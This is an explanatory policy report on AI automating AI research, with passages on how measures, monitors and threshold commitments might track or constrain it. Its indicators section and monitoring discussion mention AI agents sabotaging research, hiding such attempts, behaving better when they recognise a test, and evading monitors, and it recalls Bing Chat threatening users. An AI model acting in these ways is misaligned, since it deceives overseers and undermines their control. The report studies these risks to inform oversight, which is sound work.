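The index can rise faster than AI's usefulness because it counts how much work passes a threshold. Suppose Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 60% in August. Many tasks would then move from "collaborates" to "leads", even though Claude's contribution to each grew by only a third. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor its main measurements.

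People were still involved in every measured area of Anthropic's research in August, but it is hard to tell how closely they supervised the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any time. Software monitored all their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people for review. Engineers also direct and check their own agents. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish covers how well staff understand the work.

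OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

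### Experiments and research judgment

AI does best at research when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

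The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test is evidence of how quickly Claude has improved at speeding up code, but it does not mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and companies have already optimized the code for their largest training runs. METR's agents made much smaller gains on NanoGPT's code, which was already fast.

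AI agents have also done well on a less narrow problem in AI safety research, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measure how much a method closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

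Agents have had less success when experienced researchers judged the result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, unlike Anthropic's two experiments, the study tests whether agents can produce research that specialists accept without a score to measure their progress.

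Anthropic tried to measure judgment directly. It selected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

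The researcher had chosen badly in all of those cases, which made the comparison easier for the models. When Anthropic ran it on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers usually choose well, letting the model make every decision would probably make the research worse. But the models have become better at finding a better option when a person chooses badly, which is useful to a researcher who can ignore bad suggestions.

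Anthropic thinks Claude's weak judgment may matter less than it seems. It argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at such work. People could then spend their time choosing directions, and each could steer far more research. This is plausible, but Anthropic also reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff with AI help now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. Both problems limit how much of the extra work leads to better models.

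### From productivity to the pace of progress

Even a large gain in researchers' productivity may have a modest effect on capability progress. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Because staff are only part of the research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total only about 1.6-fold. On the same figures, better algorithms add about 7.1 ECI points a year and larger training runs about 9.8. If algorithms now improve 1.6 times as fast while training runs grow as before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

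(1.6 × 7.1 + 9.8) / (7.1 + 9.8) ≈ 1.25

Even if staff really have become four times as productive, progress may be only about 25% faster. Epoch measures progress of about 14 ECI points a year, so a 25% speedup would add about 3.5 points in a year and less than one in three months. The gain would appear only after a company had trained and released a model that used the new methods. The effect could be larger, because the estimate leaves out research that agents do without adding to any employee's output.

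The ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting acceleration in released models, but it doesn't rule out a gain of 25% in recent months. AI may also have contributed to progress without raising the rate. If new discoveries are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a much higher threshold for automated research. AI must compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By early October 2026, Anthropic had not publicly declared that any model had reached this threshold. Using the same figures as before, doubling the present pace through better algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve about 3.4 times as fast.

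METR estimated that the speed of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Lifland and colleagues relied on that estimate. This would be a remarkable change. If the estimate is right, AI may be contributing far more than staff surveys suggest, or Anthropic's computing power may have grown unusually fast. Progress inside a company can also be greater than the scores of its released models show. Naam, by contrast, found that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents grew only slowly. The two companies may really differ, but neither estimate isolates AI's contribution to the pace of progress.

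### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about how far these gains will go. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and later does research more and more independently. They disagreed about what happens after that, and researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

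Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion probably doesn't hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through publications on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through recommendations and professional contacts. People who worry about the subject may also have been more willing to talk about it.

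The interviews also suggest that public evidence could become less informative. Among the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can substantially speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy pointed to competition and to scarce computing power, which a company might put to better use in its own research. Others thought companies would release their best models because they need revenue and investors. If companies do hold them back, the ECI and other public scores will be late to show an acceleration.

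### Four readings of the same evidence

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought people with opposed views together for a workshop in July 2025. In the resulting report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways in which automation could proceed:

- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Some tasks resist at first, but faster progress soon overcomes them.
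- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but discoveries become too hard or too expensive to keep the loop going, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the whole. AI might write all the code and still leave people to devise research programmes or run data centres, at their usual speed.
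- With an expanding pie, research keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain essential to it.

AI's share of research rises at first in all four cases, so a figure such as 26% is consistent with any of them. The rate at which models improve for a given amount of computing power would be a better indicator. That rate would rise with automation in an explosion and fall in a fizzle, even as AI took over the last human tasks.

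How researchers spend their time could help distinguish Amdahl's law from an expanding pie. If Amdahl's law applies, they will spend more of their time on the same few tasks that AI can't easily speed up, and faster coding will stop shortening whole projects. If the pie is expanding, their work will keep changing, and companies will have reason to keep hiring researchers even while progress speeds up. Anthropic's trouble with code review looks like Amdahl's law, but it could be temporary, because Claude now reviews code too. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

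Toner and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly AI acquires a sequence of research skills: engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and finally setting strategy. Increasingly short intervals between these stages would be evidence for the explosion, while a long delay before reaching one would be evidence for a bottleneck. But evidence about strategy may appear only shortly before full automation. When the report came out, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy.

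New data probably won't settle ahead of time how fast AI will progress, because each side can explain away awkward results. When models struggled with a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software tools that developers would soon improve. Rapid automation of coding could likewise be the start of a general trend or a sign that AI will soon run out of easy tasks. Forecasters on both sides could make such evidence more useful by stating beforehand which results would change their minds, and by when.

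Participants also disagreed about whether AI able to automate AI research would be good at almost everything else. Some thought it would, while others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the real world. They could test this by measuring how much data models need to learn an unfamiliar task. If that amount falls sharply as AI takes over more research, abilities will probably spread quickly to other fields. If it doesn't, governments may have some time before an acceleration inside AI companies has effects elsewhere.

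### Indicators to track

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for AI companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Some measure automation or progress, and others concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control AI research.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work, before companies rely on it | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects, and answers can leak into training data |
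| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Drills in which AI has orders to sabotage research | How often a company's safeguards catch it | The setting is artificial, and AI might never try this without orders |
| Tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Models may recognize a test and behave better |
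| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | How fast algorithms and data improve | The best possible score may not rise, and larger training runs can cause some of the gain |
| Staff surveys on AI's usefulness | Which tasks and teams gain most | People misjudge their own productivity and forget tasks that AI has taken over |
| AI's role in major decisions | How much depends on AI's judgment | Staff may play down AI's role, and the decisions may be bad |
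| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Hours don't measure output or attention |
| Defects in AI's work | Whether human review keeps up | Nobody counts undiscovered errors, and companies define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | A growing need for oversight | AI may hide attempts, and confusion can look like sabotage |
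| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last human tasks |
| How companies use their computing power | A shift towards running AI researchers | Customer demand and more efficient software also change the figures |
| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from paying staff to paying for machines | Larger training runs and chip prices have the same effect |
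| What AI may do without approval | How much independence AI has | Staff may ignore the rules or approve requests without checking them |

Such numbers need context. Anthropic has reported that its monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions it analysed from August, or roughly 21,000 per billion. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or that the software misses most attempts. Sabotage drills would help distinguish between these explanations, because the company knows how many attempts it ordered.

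Safety research's share of computing power is just as easy to misread. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Anthropic warns that safety research can take a lot of staff time without needing much computing. Repeating the measurement over several years would be more informative, especially alongside figures on how safety researchers and other staff divide their time.

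Several indicators are easy to produce because companies already record their spending, staff numbers and use of computers, and many publish test results. Tracking how researchers spend their time is harder because it requires new software and raises privacy concerns. Counting defects is harder still, because people and AI often write the same piece of work, and errors in a research paper may take years to be discovered.

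Most of the indicators show automation only after it has happened, and some could barely change at the most important moment. A rise in AI's share of research from 98% to 99% is only one point, but it halves the work left to people. If that work was limiting the pace of research, research could then go up to twice as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could dramatically accelerate research after a long period in which high automation had seemed to make little difference.

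Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves. Some may understate automation if they fear government intervention, while a company that is raising money has an incentive to overstate it. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organizations check the results or run the staff surveys, using the same questions at every company.

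## When to act before the evidence is settled

Most indicators of automated AI research would show an acceleration only after it had begun. A government that fears a dangerous capability may therefore have to choose its protections without a clear warning. It can pay for a protection now, or wait and pay only if a warning comes. Waiting saves money if the capability never arrives, but it can lead to serious harm if the capability arrives before the protection works.

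### A rule for acting early

Let p be the chance that the capability arrives within the period the government is planning for, and H the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared. A protective measure costs c and prevents a share r of that loss. Let w be the chance that, if the capability arrives, there is enough warning to put the measure in place.

A government that acts now always pays c. If the capability arrives, it also suffers the part of the loss that the measure cannot prevent, so its expected cost is

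c + p × (1 − r) × H

A government that waits pays nothing if the capability never arrives. If the capability arrives after a timely warning, the government pays c and suffers the reduced loss. If it arrives without one, the government suffers the whole loss. The expected cost of waiting is

p × [w × (c + (1 − r) × H) + (1 − w) × H]

Acting now is cheaper when the cost of acting is below the cost of waiting. Subtracting p × (1 − r) × H from both gives the rule: act now if

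p × [w × c + (1 − w) × r × H] > c

The term w × c is money the government would have spent later anyway, and (1 − w) × r × H is the loss that only early action can prevent.

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent 40% of a loss of 50, or 20. If the measure turns out to be needed, waiting costs 1 with a timely warning and 20 without one. When a timely warning is 80% likely, the expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, and acting now is better if p, the probability that the measure will be needed, is above 1/4.8, or about 21%. When a timely warning is only 20% likely, the expected cost rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2, and the threshold for p falls to about 6%.

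The chance of a warning can matter more than forecasters' disagreement about how likely the capability is. With these numbers, forecasters who put that likelihood at 16% and 7% should both wait if warnings are reliable and both act if they are not.

### How fast progress shortens the warning

Suppose the first convincing sign of danger appears when models can do tasks an eighth as long as the dangerous task. The time horizon must then double three times before models can do the dangerous task itself. If it doubles every 196 days, the government has about 19 months to act. If it doubles every four months, the government has a year, and if it doubles every 89 days, about nine months. A measure that takes 15 months to set up would be ready in time only with the 196-day doubling time.

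Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for acting early even if nobody changes their estimate of p. It usually raises p too, because more capabilities arrive within the planning period. It can also weaken the case, because a measure may become outdated sooner and AI may help people build defences faster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* similarly uses an economic model to show that if a technology's harms are large and grow in proportion to its productivity, faster growth means society should adopt it more slowly while it learns about the risks.

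A warning also helps only if people act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, gives the example of tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first American regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet. In between, tobacco companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. Where a powerful industry has reason to dispute a warning, w should be lower than the quality of the science alone would suggest.

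### What changes the answer

The rule assumes that there are no false alarms and that a measure works equally well whether a government adopts it early or late. Both assumptions matter, as does the cost. The table shows the probability above which acting now pays, again with invented numbers:

| Assumptions | Timely warning 80% likely | Timely warning 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 21% | 6% |
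| 30% chance of a false alarm if the capability is not coming | 16% | 4% |
| The measure costs three times as much | 47% | 18% |
| The early version prevents 30% of the loss, a later one 40% | never | 9% |
| The same, but a government can upgrade the early version after a warning for half its original cost | 29% | 8% |

False alarms favour acting early, because a government that waits may end up paying for the measure even though the danger never comes.

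A small loss of quality can make acting early worse than waiting. If the early version prevents 30% of the loss, it saves 15 when the capability arrives. A better version would save 20, but only if a warning comes in time. If the chance of a timely warning is 80%, waiting saves 16 on average, slightly more than acting early. If the chance is only 20%, waiting saves 4 on average, and the weaker early version is much better.

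### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Governments have begun a large, slow effort to protect against quantum computers powerful enough to break the public-key encryption that secures websites, payments and software updates, although nobody has built one yet. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that organisations had to replace this encryption before such computers existed, and even earlier where information has to stay secret for a long time.

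Mosca's inequality makes the argument precise. Let X be the number of years that information must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the encryption, and Z the years until a code-breaking computer exists. An organisation is already late if

X + Y > Z

If an organization needs Y years to replace its encryption and its data must stay secret for X years, the data it sends just before the change must stay secret until about X + Y years from now. The lead time is only Y, but X has to be added because attackers can copy encrypted data today and read it later, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If a hospital needs 10 years to change its systems and must protect records for 20, any code-breaking computer that arrives within 30 years will expose some of them.

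Once attackers have copied the data, no later warning can protect it, so w is close to zero for long-lived secrets and modest odds are enough to justify the work. According to The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When*, Mosca puts the chance of a code-breaking computer at 10% within five years and about 30% within ten. With no chance of a timely warning, the measure in the first example is worth taking if the probability is above 5%, so the argument doesn't depend on the podcast's conclusion that the world must prepare as if the event were inevitable.

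The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacement standards in August 2024 and a final transition plan in October 2026. The American dates below come from Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the British dates from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, and the European dates from Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* (2026).

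| | Early step | Most sensitive systems | Later goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Standards published in 2024 | End of 2030 for exchanging keys, end of 2031 for digital signatures | 2035 for all federal systems |
| United Kingdom | Migration plans by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 for all systems |
| European Union | National strategies by the end of 2026 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 for medium-risk uses |

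Protecting key exchange takes priority over protecting signatures because an attacker can record a key exchange now and break it years later. Forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time, so that threat comes with more warning.

Even this early start may be too late. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of standards to full use. Counting from 2024, full use would come between 2034 and 2044. Estimates of when the threat will arrive have also moved earlier. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (2026) notes that Google and some others think a code-breaking computer could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports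 that in October 2026 the US government's auditors found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately, and that some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

An earlier threat date also leads to worse measures. Waiting can allow time to design a better measure, but the work may be rushed if the wait is too long. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had planned to recommend replacing key exchange immediately but taking time to redesign other protocols, because the new signatures are much larger than the old ones. He concluded that a deadline of 2029 instead of 2035 leaves no time for the redesign.

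Preparing for advanced AI is harder than preparing for quantum computers. Cryptographers know which methods a quantum computer would break and have standard replacements, but there is no standard safeguard for a highly capable AI system. People can also argue for years about whether a model has a dangerous capability, whereas it is clear whether a quantum computer has broken a given key. Preparing for a quantum computer that never arrives mainly wastes money and effort, while a mistaken restriction on AI could also delay useful medicines or software.

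A stolen or freely downloadable model can become more dangerous as people build better software around it, just as copied data becomes more dangerous as computers improve. In both cases, a protection adopted later cannot undo the copying.

### How much evidence to require

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced models, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, seventeen researchers argued in an article that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

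Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks because the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory get less study. A good record can also precede a disaster, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches.

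Some evidence of danger never gets written down, because lawyers commonly advise companies against recording dangers in documents that could be used against them in court. Companies may therefore have good reason to avoid producing the evidence that a government is waiting for.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require a label sooner. They list 15 process measures for AI, such as registering models and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI safety institute.

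Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker than the distinction. Tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change are cases where the early alarm was right and industry was wrong to call for delay. A fair test would also count the alarms that proved false. They also consider the downside of registration practically negligible, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but an independent risk assessment takes far more staff and money. They point out that the largest developers had already promised to assess risks, but that is little evidence of how heavy the burden would be for smaller ones.

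The California Report discusses many of the same issues. One of its lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues criticize. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. For example, nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. Energy companies' own climate models are another example. ExxonMobil's researchers projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

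The report also uses the internet to show how delay can limit later choices. The internet's designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed were still there as the network became commercial, and by then the basic design was much harder to change.

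The report still recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The biology trial measured this by comparing novices using AI with novices using only the internet.

So both works support measures that produce evidence. The remaining disagreement is about restrictions, and no single standard of proof fits them. Demanding near-certainty before acting makes sense if a timely warning is almost guaranteed, or if the restriction's benefits would barely outweigh its drawbacks even if the danger were certain. Otherwise, the required probability of danger should be lower for restrictions with smaller drawbacks and for dangers that are likely to arrive without a timely warning.

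Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against. If they are right, a precise figure is of little use. But a government that declines to act has also judged that the probability is too low to justify acting. It may be easier to defend "probably more than 6%" or "probably less than 47%" than any exact number.

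### Deferring the most speculative risks

Google DeepMind takes a middle position. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) prefer to "observe and mitigate" most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm and addressing any that appears. They think premature rules often backfire, and they cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But they reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting to observe such a harm before acting would be too dangerous.

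Even among severe risks, they work only on those whose underlying capabilities they can foresee. They defer work on superintelligence, AI systems that edit their own parameters, and goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use. Safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and some of the fears may prove unfounded.

Waiting is safe only if the danger becomes visible in time. Shah and colleagues expect this because AI capabilities have mostly improved without large jumps as computing power and research effort grew. But they assume only that progress is smooth relative to those inputs, not over time. If automated research multiplied the inputs quickly, capabilities could improve smoothly relative to them and still go from harmless to dangerous within weeks. Shah and colleagues recognize this problem and propose using AI to speed up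 safety research as well. That would help if AI speeds up both kinds of research about equally, which they think is likely in the near term but uncertain later.

One of Shah and colleagues' reasons for deferring goal drift has already weakened. In 2025 they judged that AI systems were far behind people at learning new skills on the spot, and mentioned the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that ability. AI systems have since improved rapidly on those puzzles. Shah and colleagues also had other reasons, including limits in the design of current models, and solving such puzzles does not show that a model's aims will drift. But when a risk is deferred, someone needs to check regularly whether the reasons for deferring it still hold.

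### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the power to regulate to a real option, the economists' term for the right to make an investment later without any duty to make it. A government that passes a law now gives up the chance to write a better one when it knows more. Existing rules also cover AI in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection and court rulings.

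A mistaken law may be hard to repeal because companies have organized their work around it and officials have built careers on it. It can also protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $10 million. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdens that favour established companies. Each year of delay to a useful product also harms the people it would have helped, including some who never learn what they missed.

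Some harms may also become visible only through use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if regulators learn mainly from real-world adoption, faster adoption can be better because problems surface sooner. Whether AI will replace workers, for example, is hard to find out in a laboratory, so a government that slowed adoption to study this might learn little.

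Gans's argument is strong for harms that people can reverse, but learning from use helps little if the harm is catastrophic. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, explains that the conclusion is weaker when a company cannot withdraw a system or repair the damage.

Irreversibility thus supports caution about both laws and technology. *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes an idea that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described in 1974. When a decision cannot be undone and its effects are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own. A legislature can usually repeal a law, though with difficulty, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The option worth keeping may therefore be the option not to release such a model.

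Climate economists have tried to measure this trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the value of waiting rises with the uncertainty it removes and falls with the permanent damage that occurs in the meantime. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. With realistic figures, studies usually find that the permanent damage matters more than what people learn by waiting, which favours early action. AI has no comparable body of measurements, so we cannot assume that the climate result applies to it.

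Rinehart argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. If that is right, it is a much stronger reason to build the means of detection now than to leave everything as it is, because they also take time to develop.

A government could also let the technology grow but limit how fast it grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology by scaling it up and letting time pass. The firm gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, so it tends to move too fast. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows. A firm that stays below the cap has a reason to be careful, and its care also benefits everyone else. However, the model has only one firm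 and a regulator who can observe the scale of the firm's technology and enforce the cap.

### When a rival faces the same choice

When several companies or countries are involved, the value of a measure depends on what the others do. Suppose a measure prevents 40% of the loss if every major country adopts it, but only 10% if one country acts alone. With a 20% chance of a timely warning, the probability needed to justify acting rises from about 6% if they all act to about 24% if only one does. Each country could then reasonably decline a measure that all of them would want to adopt together.

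*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses this problem for two players who must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, and each start causes expected damage of d to each player. If d is 3/4, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who starts is better off by 1/4 than if it doesn't, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, which is worse than the 0 each would get if neither started.

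The result changes if the dangers overlap, so that two starts are no more dangerous than one. With d at 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2, so neither wants to go first. But once one player has started, the other faces the same danger whether or not it starts, and can reduce its loss from 3/2 to 1/2 by starting too. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, where each lights candles only because the other will do so anyway. Both would be safer if each could trust the other to hold back.

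Real companies are not identical, and they disagree about d. Leaders who believe the damage is small will start in either version of the game. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the outcome as much as an agreement could.

### Which measures to take first

Measures that cost less need less evidence to justify them. If the measure in the first example cost 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold for acting now would fall from 21% to about 5%, even with an 80% chance of a timely warning. The calculation has to count the benefits that a measure delays as well as the money it takes.

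Measures that a government can revise or cancel are also good candidates for early adoption. In the table, when warnings are reliable, an early version that works less well than a later one is worth adopting only if the government can upgrade it. An expiry date or a scheduled review can make a rule easier to change, but it also leaves companies less certain about what they will have to do.

Slow measures should start first because a warning is less likely to come in time for them. If the warning period is a year, a government can safely postpone a measure that takes a month, but not a two-year program to train inspectors. Yet a common habit is to do the quick things first and leave the slow ones until the danger is clearer.

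Measures that provide information help a government decide on all the others. Suppose that p is 10% and everything else is as in the first example. With a 20% chance of a timely warning, acting now is better, at an expected cost of 4. If better monitoring raised that chance to 80%, waiting would be better, at an expected cost of about 3.5. The monitoring would therefore be worth about 0.5 for this decision, half the price of the protective measure. A government facing several such decisions would pay for the monitoring only once.

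Some measures are useful under several forecasts. Ordinary computer security reduces losses from human attackers even if AI progress stalls, which offsets part of its cost. If those savings cover 0.6 of a cost of 1, a probability of only about 9% is enough to justify the remaining 0.4 when a timely warning is 80% likely.

These criteria can conflict. A new inspection agency is slow to build, which favours starting now, but it is expensive and hard to abolish. A government can begin with the parts that commit it least, such as drafting the legal powers and training a small group of inspectors. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, recommends a similar order but adds that a trial has value only if it changes what the organisation can do when it makes the larger decision. Training the first inspectors to train others would meet this condition because it shortens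 the time needed to build the full agency, while a trial that only postpones recruitment would use up warning time.

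## Reporting duties and commitments tied to thresholds

A government that trains inspectors also has to decide what they may see and what happens when they find something. In most proposals, a developer measures what its models can do, then someone outside the company checks the result. If the result crosses a stated threshold, the developer has to add a safeguard or stop, and somebody can penalize it if it doesn't. Such a promise or rule is called a threshold commitment.

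The arrangement fails if any of these five steps fails. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time (0.9^5). At 80% each, all five would work about a third of the time. These numbers are invented, and real failures tend to happen together, because a company that hides its test results will probably also resist enforcement. But a strict threshold adds little if nobody outside the company can check the tests.

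### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* urged governments to prepare controls of this sort for AI that does AI research. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*, so the paper does not bind their employers. Still, senior people at companies trying to automate research rarely ask for outside control over it.

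The paper's argument starts with how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million working days of research every day. With the paper's allowance for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers now at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and it doesn't consider whether so many researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments.

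The paper then estimates how fast such a workforce could improve AI. In three fields of AI research, the central estimates of r, the return to research effort, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average of the underlying figures, if software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

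By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks.

This calculation describes a company that has fully automated its research and faces no other bottleneck. Even then, the result is uncertain, because in two of the three fields the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain. Their case for preparing rests more on the stakes and on lead time, since an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

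Advances in AI could create three dangers. First, defences could fall behind threats. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Second, people could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to oversee AI research. Third, one company or state's modest lead could become decisive, which might tempt its rivals to strike first.

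The paper recommends that policymakers find out what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The first two priorities concern the companies directly, while the third consists mainly of emergency plans, defences against misuse and protections for the checks on government power.

Governments could require the companies to file standard reports on the main indicators of automated research. Auditors could also work inside the companies. American regulators already station resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and take a similar approach with large banks.

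To constrain an explosion, governments could allow further development only with safeguards in place, require some AI research to run on networks with no outside connection, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs in a data centre. They could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which a summary of the paper calls a speed limit on capabilities growth.

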